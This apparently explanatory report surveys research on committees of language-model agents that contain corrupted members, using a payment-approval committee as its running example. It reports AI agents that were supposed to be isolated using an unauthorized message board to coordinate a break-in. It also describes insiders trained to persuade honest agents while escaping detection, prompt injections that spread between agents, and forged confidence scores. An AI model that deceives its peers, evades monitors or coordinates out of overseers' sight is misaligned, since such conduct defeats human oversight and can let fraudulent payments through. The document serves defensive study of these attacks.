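|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| 10% | 0.841 | 0.849 |
| 20% | 0.685 | 0.755 |
| 30% | 0.500 | 0.661 |

Three corrupted members that vote without speaking leave the committee right 65.5% of the time. One corrupted member does nearly as much damage if it persuades a fifth of the correct honest members to switch, assuming each switches independently. The calculation also assumes that members who start out wrong stay wrong, so it leaves out the benefits of discussion.

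### Persuasion, conformity and copied instructions

A corrupted member can persuade other members with an argument. It can make an answer look like the majority view, and others may adopt the answer for that reason alone. Its message can also contain an instruction that other members follow and repeat.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of arguments in debates among three copies of the same model. When two members disagreed, the researchers showed one of them either the other's bare answer or its reasoning without the final answer. They then measured the ratio of the probability that this member would adopt the other's answer to the probability that it would keep its own. With Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, and the reasoning by about 3.7.

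In all three models that Batra and colleagues tested, changing a speaker's stated track record from poor to strong had a larger effect than changing the speaker's status from member of the public to professor. So if the company tells the other members about a backdoored member's excellent test results, that member could gain influence in a discussion, just as it gains weight in a weighted vote.

Conformity depends on how many members seem to hold an answer. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-SPEAR*, used prompt injection to corrupt one member of a four-member debate, so that its message looked like several members giving the same answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of maths problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. A program that counts one vote per member will count the corrupted member only once, but this doesn't help if honest members have already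 changed their answers.

The size of these drops is uncertain. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each set had only about 15 questions. The corrupted member also ran a stronger model than the others, so the group lost its best source of correct answers. In a group of identical models, accuracy on logical fallacies fell from 94% to 78%. Cui and Du found that the attack worked about as well with one corrupted member in six as with one in four. They also found that reasoning models relied more on their own first answers than other models did, and resisted the attack better.

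Copied instructions can spread from member to member. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, Agent Smith, in which a jailbreak (an input that makes a model ignore its safety rules) spread between agents that met in random pairs. A jailbreak can spread faster in a committee whose members all read the same transcript, because one message reaches everyone at once.

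Copying can undo much of the protection a company gains by letting only one member read a supplier's free text. If an injection works 30% of the time and the members don't talk, the committee rejects 96.9% of the fraudulent invoices that carry it. Suppose instead that a member that follows the hidden sentence repeats it to the other eight, and each of them follows it with the same probability. The share that the committee rejects then falls to

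0.7 × 0.980 + 0.3 × 0.500 = 0.836.

### What members say and what they answer in private

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how far a false claim spreads through discussion alone. Ten copies of one model discussed a factual question, such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, for 16 rounds. In some discussions all ten were honest, and in others one or three of them kept asserting the same plausible false answer. The honest members had no warning and no instruction to check facts. Every member spoke once per round, in random order, and could see the messages from the previous five rounds.

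After each round, the researchers asked every honest member the question in a separate call that the others couldn't see. Another model classified these private answers and judged whether each public message endorsed, rejected, hedged on or ignored the false claim. The experiment covered six models and 143 questions from three collections. The researchers chose questions on which a screening model rarely or never gave the false answer unprompted.

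| Adversarial members | Honest members with the false answer at the end | Range across models and question sets | Average number of the ten on the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | at most 3% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 44.8% | 19–74% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 60.5% | 27–81% | 7.2 |

The last column counts the adversarial members as well as the honest ones. A single adversary moved an average of four honest members to its answer. The share of honest members it misled was about three quarters of the share that three adversaries misled.

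A larger group barely helped. When Huang and colleagues also paired one adversary with one honest member, the result was the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, the rate among nine honest members facing one adversary was 39.3%. The adversary's share of the messages had fallen from a half to a tenth, but the rate of false answers fell by only about a seventh, and that difference could be due to chance.

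One reason may be that converted members help to convert the rest. With three adversaries, an honest member that hadn't yet adopted the false answer adopted it in 9% of rounds when no other honest member had, and in 66% when at least five had. Part of this rise probably comes from differences between the questions, since a false answer that has already convinced five members is likely to be unusually convincing.

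Honest members were misled much more often than their public messages showed. With three adversaries, they gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of the turns in which they had been exposed to the claim, but endorsed it in their messages in only 19.7%. The next table shows what members said publicly in the turns when their private answer was false.

| Public message | Share of turns with a false private answer |
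|---|---|
| Ignored the claim | 36.6% |
| Endorsed it | 34.3% |
| Hedged | 21.2% |
| Rejected it | 7.4% |
| Unrelated | 0.5% |

Members that still had the right answer often failed to defend it. They rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

To check whether members' private answers just summarized what the group had said, Huang and colleagues returned to the saved discussions and explicitly asked members for their own view. Members kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the truth in 9.1% of cases. The false answers were already present before the round began in 87.7% of cases, so most did not come from members who spoke first and changed their minds later in the same round.

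Knowing the answer beforehand did not reliably protect members from adopting a false one. On one of the question sets, Hy3-preview and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the facts before the discussion. With three adversaries, members running Hy3-preview ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts they had known, while members running GPT-OSS-120B did so on 80%. A company that chooses members only by their test scores would miss this difference.

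These were open conversations about trivia, with no documents to consult, and mostly among small or inexpensive models. A payment reviewer can look up an invoice or a delivery record, so it should be harder to mislead. A model also made the classifications, although a check with a second model lowered the figure for three adversaries only slightly, from 60.5% to 57.8%.

### Votes and transcripts after a discussion

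If members send their final votes privately to a counting program, those votes will probably resemble their private answers more than their public messages. With one adversary among ten members, the false answer would then get five votes on average. This average doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong, because the vote might be close to five against five in every discussion, or the adversary might convert nearly everyone in half of the discussions and nobody in the rest.

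A manager who read only the transcript would see honest members endorse the false claim in about one message in five and might conclude that the committee had resisted it. A judge that picks an answer from the transcript and a monitoring program that counts endorsements have the same incomplete evidence.

The members' written reasons may not explain why they changed their answers. Batra and colleagues made members answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among Qwen3.5-9B members that later changed their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one at that point, compared with 22.3% when members reconsidered without seeing the others' messages. Many members therefore seem to have written their reasons after choosing an answer, so a check like Fan and Li's may find no contradiction between the reasons and the answer.

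A company can get better evidence by recording each member's answer privately before the discussion and after every round. The early records are important because about 80% of the eventual conversions in *Believed but Not Said* had happened by the fourth round. If seven of the nine payment reviewers reject a request at first but seven approve it at the end, and nobody has found a new document, the company has good reason to hold the payment, even if the discussion reads well.

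### Insiders that learn to persuade

The adversaries in that experiment only had instructions to push a claim. An attacker with more resources can train a member to find the arguments that work best.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an insider to debate with three honest members. An insider is a corrupted member that takes part in the discussion like any other. They first used about 3,000 recorded debates to build a model that imitated the honest members. By practising against this imitation, the insider learned which messages moved honest members towards a chosen wrong answer. In the actual debates, it drafted several messages each round and sent the one that, according to the imitation, was most likely to work.

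On 400 difficult multiple-choice questions, with three rounds of debate, the honest members' accuracy fell from 68.9% to 25.4%, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 69.1% to 25.6%. Both measures exclude the insider's own vote, so the entire loss came from honest members giving different answers. The insider's model was also smaller than theirs, at 4 billion parameters compared with 9 billion.

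Training made most of the difference. Without special training or selection among drafts, the same small model lowered the honest members' accuracy only to 61.0%. The strongest attack from earlier research lowered it to 42.8%.

Ju and colleagues also had a language model read each debate and try to name the insider. It succeeded in 13.0% of debates with the trained insider, compared with 58.7% of debates with the strongest earlier attack. It also accused a member in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. An accusation from this model would therefore be poor evidence against a particular member.

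Filtering messages recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Ju and colleagues had more success training the honest members to prefer the answers they would have given without an attack, which raised accuracy under attack to 68.8%. The training also worked against the strongest earlier attack. Without an attack, the trained members were right 71.3% of the time, slightly more than before, which suggests they didn't learn to ignore good arguments. But the researchers didn't retrain the insider against these members, and a persistent attacker probably would.

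An insider can also prevent agreement. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026), three honest GPT-4o members started at different points on a line from 0 to 20 and tried to meet at one of those points within ten rounds. They succeeded in 95% of games without an insider, 86% with an insider instructed to prevent agreement, and 83% with a trained insider. With 500 games in each condition, the three-point difference between the two insiders could easily be due to chance.

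Ju and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that earlier experiment, later repeated the game with Qwen3.5-9B and an insider that learned to write its own messages. The success rate fell from 46% to 14%. But the attack had no effect on Gemma-3-12B, one of six other models they tried, so a company can't assume its committee members would be equally vulnerable.

For a payment committee, the harm from a deadlock depends on what the company does next. If the company holds the payment, an insider can delay any invoice. If the company pays whenever the members fail to agree by a deadline, an insider can get a fraudulent invoice paid just by causing confusion.

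### Who reads whom, and who decides

A company can limit a corrupted member's influence by restricting who reads its messages. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) analyses this with a model of how opinions change. Let b be a member's confidence in the right answer, between 0 and 1. After each round, its new confidence is

γs + (1 − γ)[αb + (1 − α)a],

where s is the member's original view and a is the weighted average confidence of the members it reads. The stubbornness γ is how strongly the member returns to its original view, and α is the weight it gives its own current view compared with theirs.

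To apply this to the payment committee, suppose the eight honest members start with full confidence in the right answer (s = 1), with γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5. The corrupted member stays at 0 whatever it reads. If everyone reads everyone else with equal weight, the honest members' confidence settles at

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1/8) = 0.64.

In a star, eight outer members exchange messages only with a central one. The honest members' average confidence settles at about 0.79 when the corrupted member is on the outside and at 0.18 when it is in the centre. If honest members have no stubbornness (γ = 0), their confidence eventually falls to zero in all three cases, because the corrupted member is the only one that never changes its confidence.

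Position had a similar effect in Ju and colleagues' game. The insider did the most damage when it could communicate with every honest member, and had no effect when it communicated with only one, such as a stubborn member at the centre of a star network.

Comparisons of complete systems are harder to interpret. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o for programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

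| Structure | How messages travel | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Members working on the same task report to a higher-level one | 5.5 points |
| Flat | Members talk to one another as equals | 10.5 points |
| Linear | Each member passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |

The paper attributes the strength of the hierarchical systems to the member at the top, which sees several versions of the answer and can notice when one is wrong. But the members' roles also differed between systems, and in both linear systems the faulty agent wrote the code that later members depended on. Injected errors even improved some results, by as much as 12.1% in one debate system.

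Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, built all their groups from one model, GPT-4o-mini, and placed a covert malicious member at random. The table gives accuracy on programming problems when that member presented false information as established fact.

| Structure | No attack | One malicious member |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized: equals discuss and vote | 84% | 55% |
| Centralized: a coordinator assigns and collects the work | 72% | 61% |
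| Layered: members at different levels plan, solve and check | 76% | 66% |

Open discussion gave the best result without an attack and the worst with one. Xie and colleagues suggest that the coordinator in a centralized group limits how far false information spreads, but warn that such a group may be very vulnerable if the coordinator is malicious.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that no structure was consistently the safest. It measured how often groups of agents completed harmful tasks, not how accurately they answered questions. On web-browsing tasks, the rate was 31.0% for a star, 16.0% for a chain and 7.0% for a mesh, in which members communicate more directly with one another. On a set of software tasks, the chain had the highest rate, 42.5%, and the star had the lowest, 17.5%. The chain probably did worst there because a harmful request looks like an ordinary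 specification after passing through a few steps of a normal engineering process. A chain of payment reviewers could fail in the same way if each one treated the previous reviewer's approval as settled.

A committee's communication structure often determines who makes the final decision as well as who reads whom. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), five identical agents take a majority vote when all of them communicate, or when each reads three others. In a star, a chain or a cycle, one designated agent decides. An attacker who corrupts a random member of a group with a designated decider has a one-in-five chance of corrupting the decider, and so controlling the answer without persuading anyone. A company can avoid this by letting members discuss in a star but having a separate program count all their votes.

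### Discussion among honest members

Even honest members can lead one another into the same mistake. Batra and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with three rounds in which the same members reconsidered their answers alone. The table also compares how accurate the vote was after the debate with how accurate a vote on the members' first answers was.

| Model | Change in accuracy from first vote to vote after debate | Increase in unanimous wrong answers, compared with reconsidering alone |
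|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points (may be chance) | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

Longer debates left the members with almost no independence. After twelve rounds of debate on questions they had initially disagreed on, three members were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. By the formula for effective votes, the debating members' answers had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.97. A unanimous vote after a long discussion may be hardly better evidence than one member's opinion.

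All three models in this experiment were small, and each debate used copies of a single model. Different models might contribute more to a discussion than copies of one model. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), adding an honest member from another model family to a group with an adversary reduced the loss of correct answers in every setting.

The best reason to let members talk is that a correct minority can explain its answer. Suppose eight payment reviewers overlook a recent change to the supplier's bank account, and the ninth notices it. If they vote without discussion, the committee pays the invoice by eight votes to one. In a discussion, the ninth reviewer can point out the change, and the others can check it in the company's records.

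A correct minority doesn't persuade the majority often enough to rely on. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. The minority prevailed in at most about a quarter of these cases, and not always because it was right.

Discussion may still be worthwhile if attacks are rare. Xie and colleagues' programming results imply that a decentralized group makes fewer mistakes overall than a layered one unless a malicious member affects more than about 42% of tasks. The decentralized group's eight-point advantage without an attack could be partly chance, because each condition had only 100 problems. For payments, the comparison also has to include the size of the losses.

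A company that wants both independent votes and discussion can collect the first votes before any member sees another's message. It must also verify that members can't communicate before they cast those votes. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unauthorized message board to coordinate their break-in at Hugging Face.

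## Aggregation rules designed for corrupted members

In a plain vote, a corrupted member has as much influence as an honest one, and in an open discussion it may have more. Several research groups have designed rules that reduce this influence by using information a plain vote ignores, such as how confident each member is, how the others rate its answer, or how often it was right before. These rules are not subject to the majority barrier, which applies only to rules that treat all members alike and use nothing but their final answers. However, an attacker can try to falsify the additional information.

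### Weighting answers by confidence

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* proposes a rule called confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance (CP-WBFT). Each member's answer gets a confidence score between 0 and 1, and two steps follow.

1. Each member compares its score with those of the members it can communicate with, and adopts an answer that has a higher score than its own.
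2. The system averages the scores behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters matters only if two averages are equal.

In the simpler version, each member states its confidence. In the other, a small classifier reads the model's internal activity while the model writes its answer. The researchers trained the classifier on answers they knew to be right or wrong. The second version works only if the company runs the model itself, because hosted services don't normally reveal this activity.

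The paper claims that CP-WBFT is reliable at a fault rate of 85.7%, meaning six Byzantine members out of seven. Those six were copies of a weaker model that answered as well as it could rather than lying, such as six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside one GPT-4o mini. Each test had only ten questions, which the researchers picked because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. In the results below, every member could communicate with every other.

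| Task | Source of the score | Average member at the start | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 70.0% | 90% |
| Mathematics | Internal activity | 14.3% | 100% |
| Telling dangerous questions from harmless ones | Stated confidence | 25.7% | 30% |
| Telling dangerous questions from harmless ones | Internal activity | 14.3% | 100% |

In the first row, the average member was right 70% of the time before any communication. The one strong member gave only a seventh of the answers, so the six "Byzantine" members must have been right at least 65% of the time. In the rows for internal activity, one member in seven was right at the start, and the classifier picked its answer every time. That result is more impressive, but the classifiers were less reliable on larger sets of answers, where they were right about 85% of the time in mathematics.

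Lee and colleagues object that a Byzantine member can claim to be confident. Suppose eight payment reviewers reject a request with confidence 0.9, and a corrupted ninth approves it with confidence 1.0. In the first step, all eight can switch to "approve". Even without that step, "approve" wins with an average confidence of 1.0 against 0.9 for "reject", so the corrupted member decides the result. Adding the scores instead of averaging them would give 7.2 for "reject" and 1.0 for "approve".

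Reading the internal activity prevents this simple lie, because the company calculates the score. But the classifier learned from ordinary mistakes, and the experiments didn't include a member that follows a planted instruction. Such a member may be in a different internal state from one that is bad at arithmetic.

### Letting members rate one another

Lee and colleagues propose a rule called Self-Anchored Consensus, which ignores whatever a member claims about itself.

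1. Each member answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the members it can communicate with.
3. It rates every answer it receives.
4. Among the answers it rated below its own, it drops the lowest-rated ones, up to a fixed number F. The designer sets F to the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any member might have.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their ratings, then revises its own answer or keeps it. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds.

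Each member calls its model once at the start and twice per round. With nine members and six rounds, that makes 9 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 117 calls per question, compared with nine for a plain vote.

Dropping messages could split the members into groups that no longer influence one another. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which means that for any two groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a member with at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group. Even if this member drops F of them, it still hears from at least one outsider. If all nine payment reviewers communicate with one another, the condition holds for F up to 4.

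Under these conditions, a reliable member never keeps an answer that it rated below all the answers from reliable members. This guarantee depends on the member's ratings, so a convincing false answer stays if the member rates it above the honest ones.

In one test, four copies of GPT-5 and two of GPT-4o answered 30 commonsense questions together with one adversary. The adversary replayed stored answers from a weaker model and claimed a confidence of 1.0. All seven could communicate. Under CP-WBFT, the average member's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3%, while under Self-Anchored Consensus it stayed at 69.5%. The next table gives the accuracy of a majority vote after six rounds in this test and three others.

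| Questions | Members | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | 4 GPT-5, 2 GPT-4o, 1 adversary | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 4 GPT-4o mini, 2 GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1 adversary | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B, 1 adversary | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol, 3 adversaries | 10.0% | 93.3% |

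The gaps are far too large to be due to chance, even with 30 questions. But CP-WBFT is easy to beat when an adversary falsifies the one number it depends on. In the last row, all four GPT-5.6 Sol members were right on every problem before exchanging any messages. They were a majority of the seven members, so a plain vote on the first answers would have scored 100%, whereas Self-Anchored Consensus scored 93.3% after six rounds.

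The rule is therefore most useful where members have to communicate anyway, for instance because no trusted program can count their votes. It can also help weak members. On the 100 mathematics problems, the accuracy of the GPT-3.5 Turbo members rose from 26% to 34%.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rule needs members that can recognize a good answer. An overconfident member may give correct answers low ratings, drop them and stay wrong. They also tested only one kind of adversary, which did not try to be convincing. The insider that Ju and colleagues trained to persuade honest members would be a much harder test. Honest members that share a blind spot would also give one another's mistakes high ratings.

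### Separate evaluators and the median of their scores

Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, uses different models to answer a question and to rate the answers. Workers answer the question without seeing one another's answers. Evaluators then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, follows the instructions, fits the context and reasons logically. The system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' five-part scores for each answer and selects the answer with the best result. A corrupted minority of evaluators can't move this median arbitrarily far. The design assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest.

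In the experiments, Byzantine workers inserted advertisements into ordinary answers or changed the numbers in them. Byzantine evaluators gave those answers full marks and the honest ones zero. Jo and Park report that DecentLLMs tolerated such members and chose better answers than voting on a single leader's proposal did. Some of this improvement may come from having stronger models choose the answer, because the workers were small open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and the evaluators included o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

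An honest majority of evaluators isn't always enough. Suppose two of seven evaluators are corrupted and there is only one criterion, so the geometric median is the ordinary median.

| Answer | Five honest scores | Two corrupted scores | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 0, 0 | 13 |
| Wrong | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 20, 20 | 14 |

Every honest evaluator scores the right answer one point higher than the wrong one, but the wrong answer wins. Some honest evaluators give higher scores than others, so the corrupted scores can pull the right answer's median down and the wrong answer's median up enough to reverse the result. If each evaluator had instead voted for the answer it scored higher, the right answer would have won by five votes to two. The median protects better when the wrong answer is obviously bad, as an answer containing an advertisement usually is.

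### Writing one answer in turns

*The Consensus Trap* proposes that members write a single answer together. The first member writes up to 100 tokens, the second continues, and so on in a fixed order until the answer is complete. Each member sees its own instructions and everything written so far. If one member writes that a hotel has too few rooms, the next has to continue from that objection. A group of five writes five such answers and votes on them.

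The paper gives a condition under which this makes progress, even if most members are corrupted. Let R be the smallest amount by which an honest turn reduces the error in the shared text on average, and D the largest amount by which a corrupted turn increases it on average. A full round of turns reduces the expected error if

(number of honest members) × R > (number of corrupted members) × D.

If five of the nine payment reviewers are corrupted, an honest turn would have to remove more than 1.25 times as much error as a corrupted turn adds.

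To test whether this is realistic, the researchers ran the method on 32 algebra questions with Llama 3.3 70B and three corrupted members out of five. After each turn, an uncorrupted copy of the model read the text, and they measured, in log-odds, how strongly it favoured the right answer over the attacker's. An average honest turn added 0.352 and an average corrupted turn subtracted 0.047, so a full round gained 2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.56. The text therefore improved on average in this test, but results from one model and one set of questions don't establish the values of R and D.

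The main experiments covered five models and six benchmarks in mathematics, logic and keeping track of moved objects. The researchers corrupted a member by adding to its prompt a sentence that expressed confidence in a particular wrong answer. Taking turns was on average 0.1 percentage points more accurate than a plain vote when one or two of the five members were corrupted, and 25.1 points more accurate when three or four were. Results varied widely between models and tasks. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the plain vote, then that of taking turns.

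| Model and task | Two of five corrupted | Three of five | Four of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, tracking objects | 93.0% → 94.5% | 0.8% → 89.1% | 0% → 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, algebra | 81.2% → 64.1% | 17.2% → 54.7% | 9.4% → 35.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, tracking objects | 86.7% → 88.3% | 71.9% → 73.4% | 48.4% → 43.8% |

A committee of Qwen2.5-Coder members would lose 17 points on algebra if two members were corrupted, and this case is probably more common than a corrupted majority. A company would therefore have to test the method on its own models and questions before using it.

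Taking turns also beat a two-round debate, by 5.3 points with a corrupted minority and 21.1 points with a corrupted majority. In a debate, a member reads the others' objections only after writing a complete answer, when it may be harder to change the answer. On the researchers' hardware, taking turns took only about 10% longer than voting.

The method is vulnerable because the published algorithm ends the answer as soon as any member produces the end-of-text token. A corrupted member could state its answer and end the text on its first turn, before later members could object. If the honest members needed more than one round to finish, a single corrupted member could do this in all five answers. The corrupted members in the experiments didn't try this, because their instructions only told them which answer to favour.

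The questions in these experiments also had checkable answers. A payment reviewer can check the delivery records to test a claim that the goods never arrived. It's less clear that an honest turn would prevail if the members were judging whether a supplier seems trustworthy.

### Learning from past answers

Another approach is to judge members by their record. Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, estimate each member's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers. Their committee of three models discusses a question for three rounds. A program ignores the arguments and tracks only which answer each member proposes, challenges or concedes to, weighting these moves by the member's estimated reliability.

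In the simplest case, with two possible answers and one vote per member, each member gets the usual log-odds weight, which is negative if the member is right less than half the time. A member that is right 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.39, so its vote for "approve" counts as much toward "reject" as a "reject" vote from a member that is right 80% of the time.

Stan and Napoletano also test a fuller version, which estimates how often each member gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. The payment committee would need this version. A corrupted reviewer that approves everything is right on 95% of requests if 5% are fraudulent, so a single reliability figure would give it a large positive weight. The fuller version would give its vote no weight, because the reviewer approves fraudulent and legitimate requests equally often. The company must include enough frauds among the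 test questions, though, because 25 randomly chosen requests would contain none 28% of the time.

In the main experiment, the adversaries were language models instructed to argue against the right answer without being noticed. They kept the same places in the committee throughout, including on the test questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Questions | Rule | No adversary | One of three | Two of three |
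|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false claims | Plain vote | 73.4 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| | One reliability figure per member | 75.1 | 79.4 | 73.4 |
| | Fuller version | 75.8 | 81.2 | 89.2 |
| Medical research, three options | Plain vote | 61.9 | 44.2 | 20.9 |
| | One reliability figure per member | 61.4 | 60.8 | 47.1 |
| | Fuller version | 60.4 | 74.4 | 84.0 |
| General knowledge, four options | Plain vote | 77.0 | 67.1 | 43.3 |
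| | One reliability figure per member | 76.4 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
| | Fuller version | 76.2 | 75.2 | 72.1 |

On the first two sets of questions, the fuller version was more accurate with two adversaries than with none. Stan and Napoletano explain that a consistently wrong member is informative once the rule has identified it. But the adversaries had been told the correct answer so that they could argue against it. Reversing their votes therefore recovered information that no honest member had. A real attacker's reviewer usually won't know the right answer to every request, and if it approves everything, reversing its votes reveals nothing about the right answer. The accuracies above 80% are probably too optimistic for this reason.

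The test questions with known answers are essential. When Stan and Napoletano estimated reliability only from how often members agreed, accuracy with two adversaries was 17.8% on the claims and 0.1% on general knowledge. The two adversaries agreed with each other, so the method rated them as the reliable members. Other rules that infer weights from agreement, like the one Rozza and colleagues use, could fail in the same way.

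In 11 of 12 comparisons under attack, the rules were more accurate when they used only the members' first answers than after discussion. With one reliability figure per member and two adversaries, discussion reduced accuracy on the claims from 93.3% to 73.6% because the adversaries persuaded the honest member to change its answer.

A record is useful only if members keep behaving as they did on the test questions. Stan and Napoletano tested two cases in which the members' behavior changes.

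In one experiment, both adversaries behaved well on the test questions and turned hostile afterwards. The rule therefore gave them extra weight, and accuracy on the claims fell to 17%, compared with 37% for a plain vote. When the adversaries were already hostile for the last fifth of the test questions, the version of the rule with one figure per member recovered to 45%, and it reached 72% when they were hostile throughout the test questions. The fuller version recovered more slowly at first because it has more to learn. It reached only 26% when the last fifth was hostile, but eventually reached 90%.

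In the other case, a program corrupted two randomly chosen members on each question, so no member had a distinctive record. When corrupted votes were wrong 40% of the time, neither version did better than a plain vote, which was about 56% accurate. When corrupted votes were always wrong, the fuller version reached 81% accuracy, because every member was wrong more often than right and it reversed all three members' votes. This works only if the attacker keeps corrupting the members equally often.

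### How the experiments created corrupted members

None of these experiments used a member with poisoned training data or altered weights.

| Rule | Corrupted members in the experiments | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | Weaker models doing their best | Confidence scores that a member can't falsify |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Stored answers from a weaker model, with a false claim of confidence | Honest members that can recognize a good answer |
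| DecentLLMs | Ordinary answers with advertisements or changed numbers, and evaluators with fixed scores | An honest majority of capable evaluators |
| Taking turns | A sentence in the prompt favouring a wrong answer | Checkable answers, and corrupted members that respond to correction |
| Weights from past answers | Instructions to argue against the right answer, or votes changed by a program | Members with stable identities and habits |

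A model corrupted only by its prompt keeps its ordinary training, including its tendency to continue a sound argument sensibly. In *The Consensus Trap*, five corrupted copies of Llama 3.3 voting alone never tracked the objects correctly. When three of them took turns with two honest copies, the group was right 89.1% of the time, so the corrupted members must often have continued the honest reasoning. Some models hardly followed the planted sentence. Five corrupted copies of Llama 4 Scout were still right on 80.5% of the easier logic questions. Stan and Napoletano also report that a strong correct argument sometimes persuaded their adversaries.

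A member with altered weights might not abandon the planted answer in this way. An attacker can train it to return to that answer whatever the others write, or to end the shared text early. But the backdoor might also be less effective than expected, because one that works on complete answers may not work when the member has to continue another member's half-finished answer. Researchers could test this by repeating the turn-taking experiment with a fine-tuned backdoor in place of the added sentence.

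Planted sentences are a fairly realistic test of prompt injection, but the experiments planted them only in the corrupted members' prompts, whereas all nine payment reviewers may read the same invoice. Taking turns helps only if some members haven't read the injected text or can resist it, and a member that follows the injection can pass it on to the others through the shared answer. The company would still have to limit which members read the supplier's free text. A member's record helps little here, because the member behaves normally on every other supplier's invoices.

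A member with a backdoor from poisoned data or tampered weights behaves much like one that turns hostile after the test, so its record doesn't reveal the backdoor. Members' ratings of one another may be more useful, because a backdoor that changes a member's own answer can leave its judgement of other answers intact. Fan and Li found this with backdoors planted through prompts. But if five of nine members load the same bad file, that is more corrupted members than Self-Anchored Consensus allows for.

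A rule that weights members by their past answers works best against degradation after deployment. A degraded member doesn't behave differently when tested, so its errors on new questions with known answers will eventually lower its weight. Self-reported confidence is a poor substitute, because a member whose answers have become less accurate may report the same confidence as before.

### Declining to answer

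A committee doesn't have to decide every case. The payment committee could approve a request if at least seven members approve it, reject it if at least seven reject it, and send all other requests to a person. The results below assume that honest members are right 80% of the time and err independently.

| Members that always vote wrong | Right decision | Wrong decision | Sent to a person | Wrong under a plain vote |
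|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.8% | 0.03% | 26.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50.3% | 0.1% | 49.5% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 0.5% | 78.6% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 0% | 1.7% | 98.3% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.8% | 94.2% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 18.1% | 81.9% | 100% |

This rule offers some protection even against a corrupted majority, because four honest members can usually prevent seven votes for the wrong answer. But an attacker can easily overload the company's staff. If the company handles 1,000 requests a day, its staff would normally review about 260, but with three corrupted members they would have to review about 980. In this denial-of-service attack, the attacker gets nothing approved but makes the committee useless. The staff might also start approving requests without reading them properly, and could then let a fraudulent payment through.

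Checking for disagreement also misses mistakes that the members share. With nobody corrupted, the nine-member committee makes a wrong decision on 0.03% of requests if the members' errors are independent, but on 5.3% if the errors have a correlation of 0.3 because some requests are harder than others. In Stan and Napoletano's data, unanimous committees were wrong 18% of the time. If all nine members follow an injected instruction, their vote will also be unanimous, so no person will see the request.

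*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns either a decision signed by enough members or a refusal to decide. It reached a decision on 72% of tasks when the corrupted members answered without seeing the others' answers, and on 64% when they could read the honest answers first. The payment committee can deny an attacker this advantage by keeping every vote secret until all nine members have voted.

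Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own rules for when to refuse. In their example, five of eight honest members judged that there was insufficient evidence to assess a claim, and three judged that the evidence supported it. Two corrupted members joined the three, which produced a tie, and the published tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The system therefore certified the answer that most honest members had rejected. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote. With this change, the share of tasks the system decided fell by at most two percentage points.

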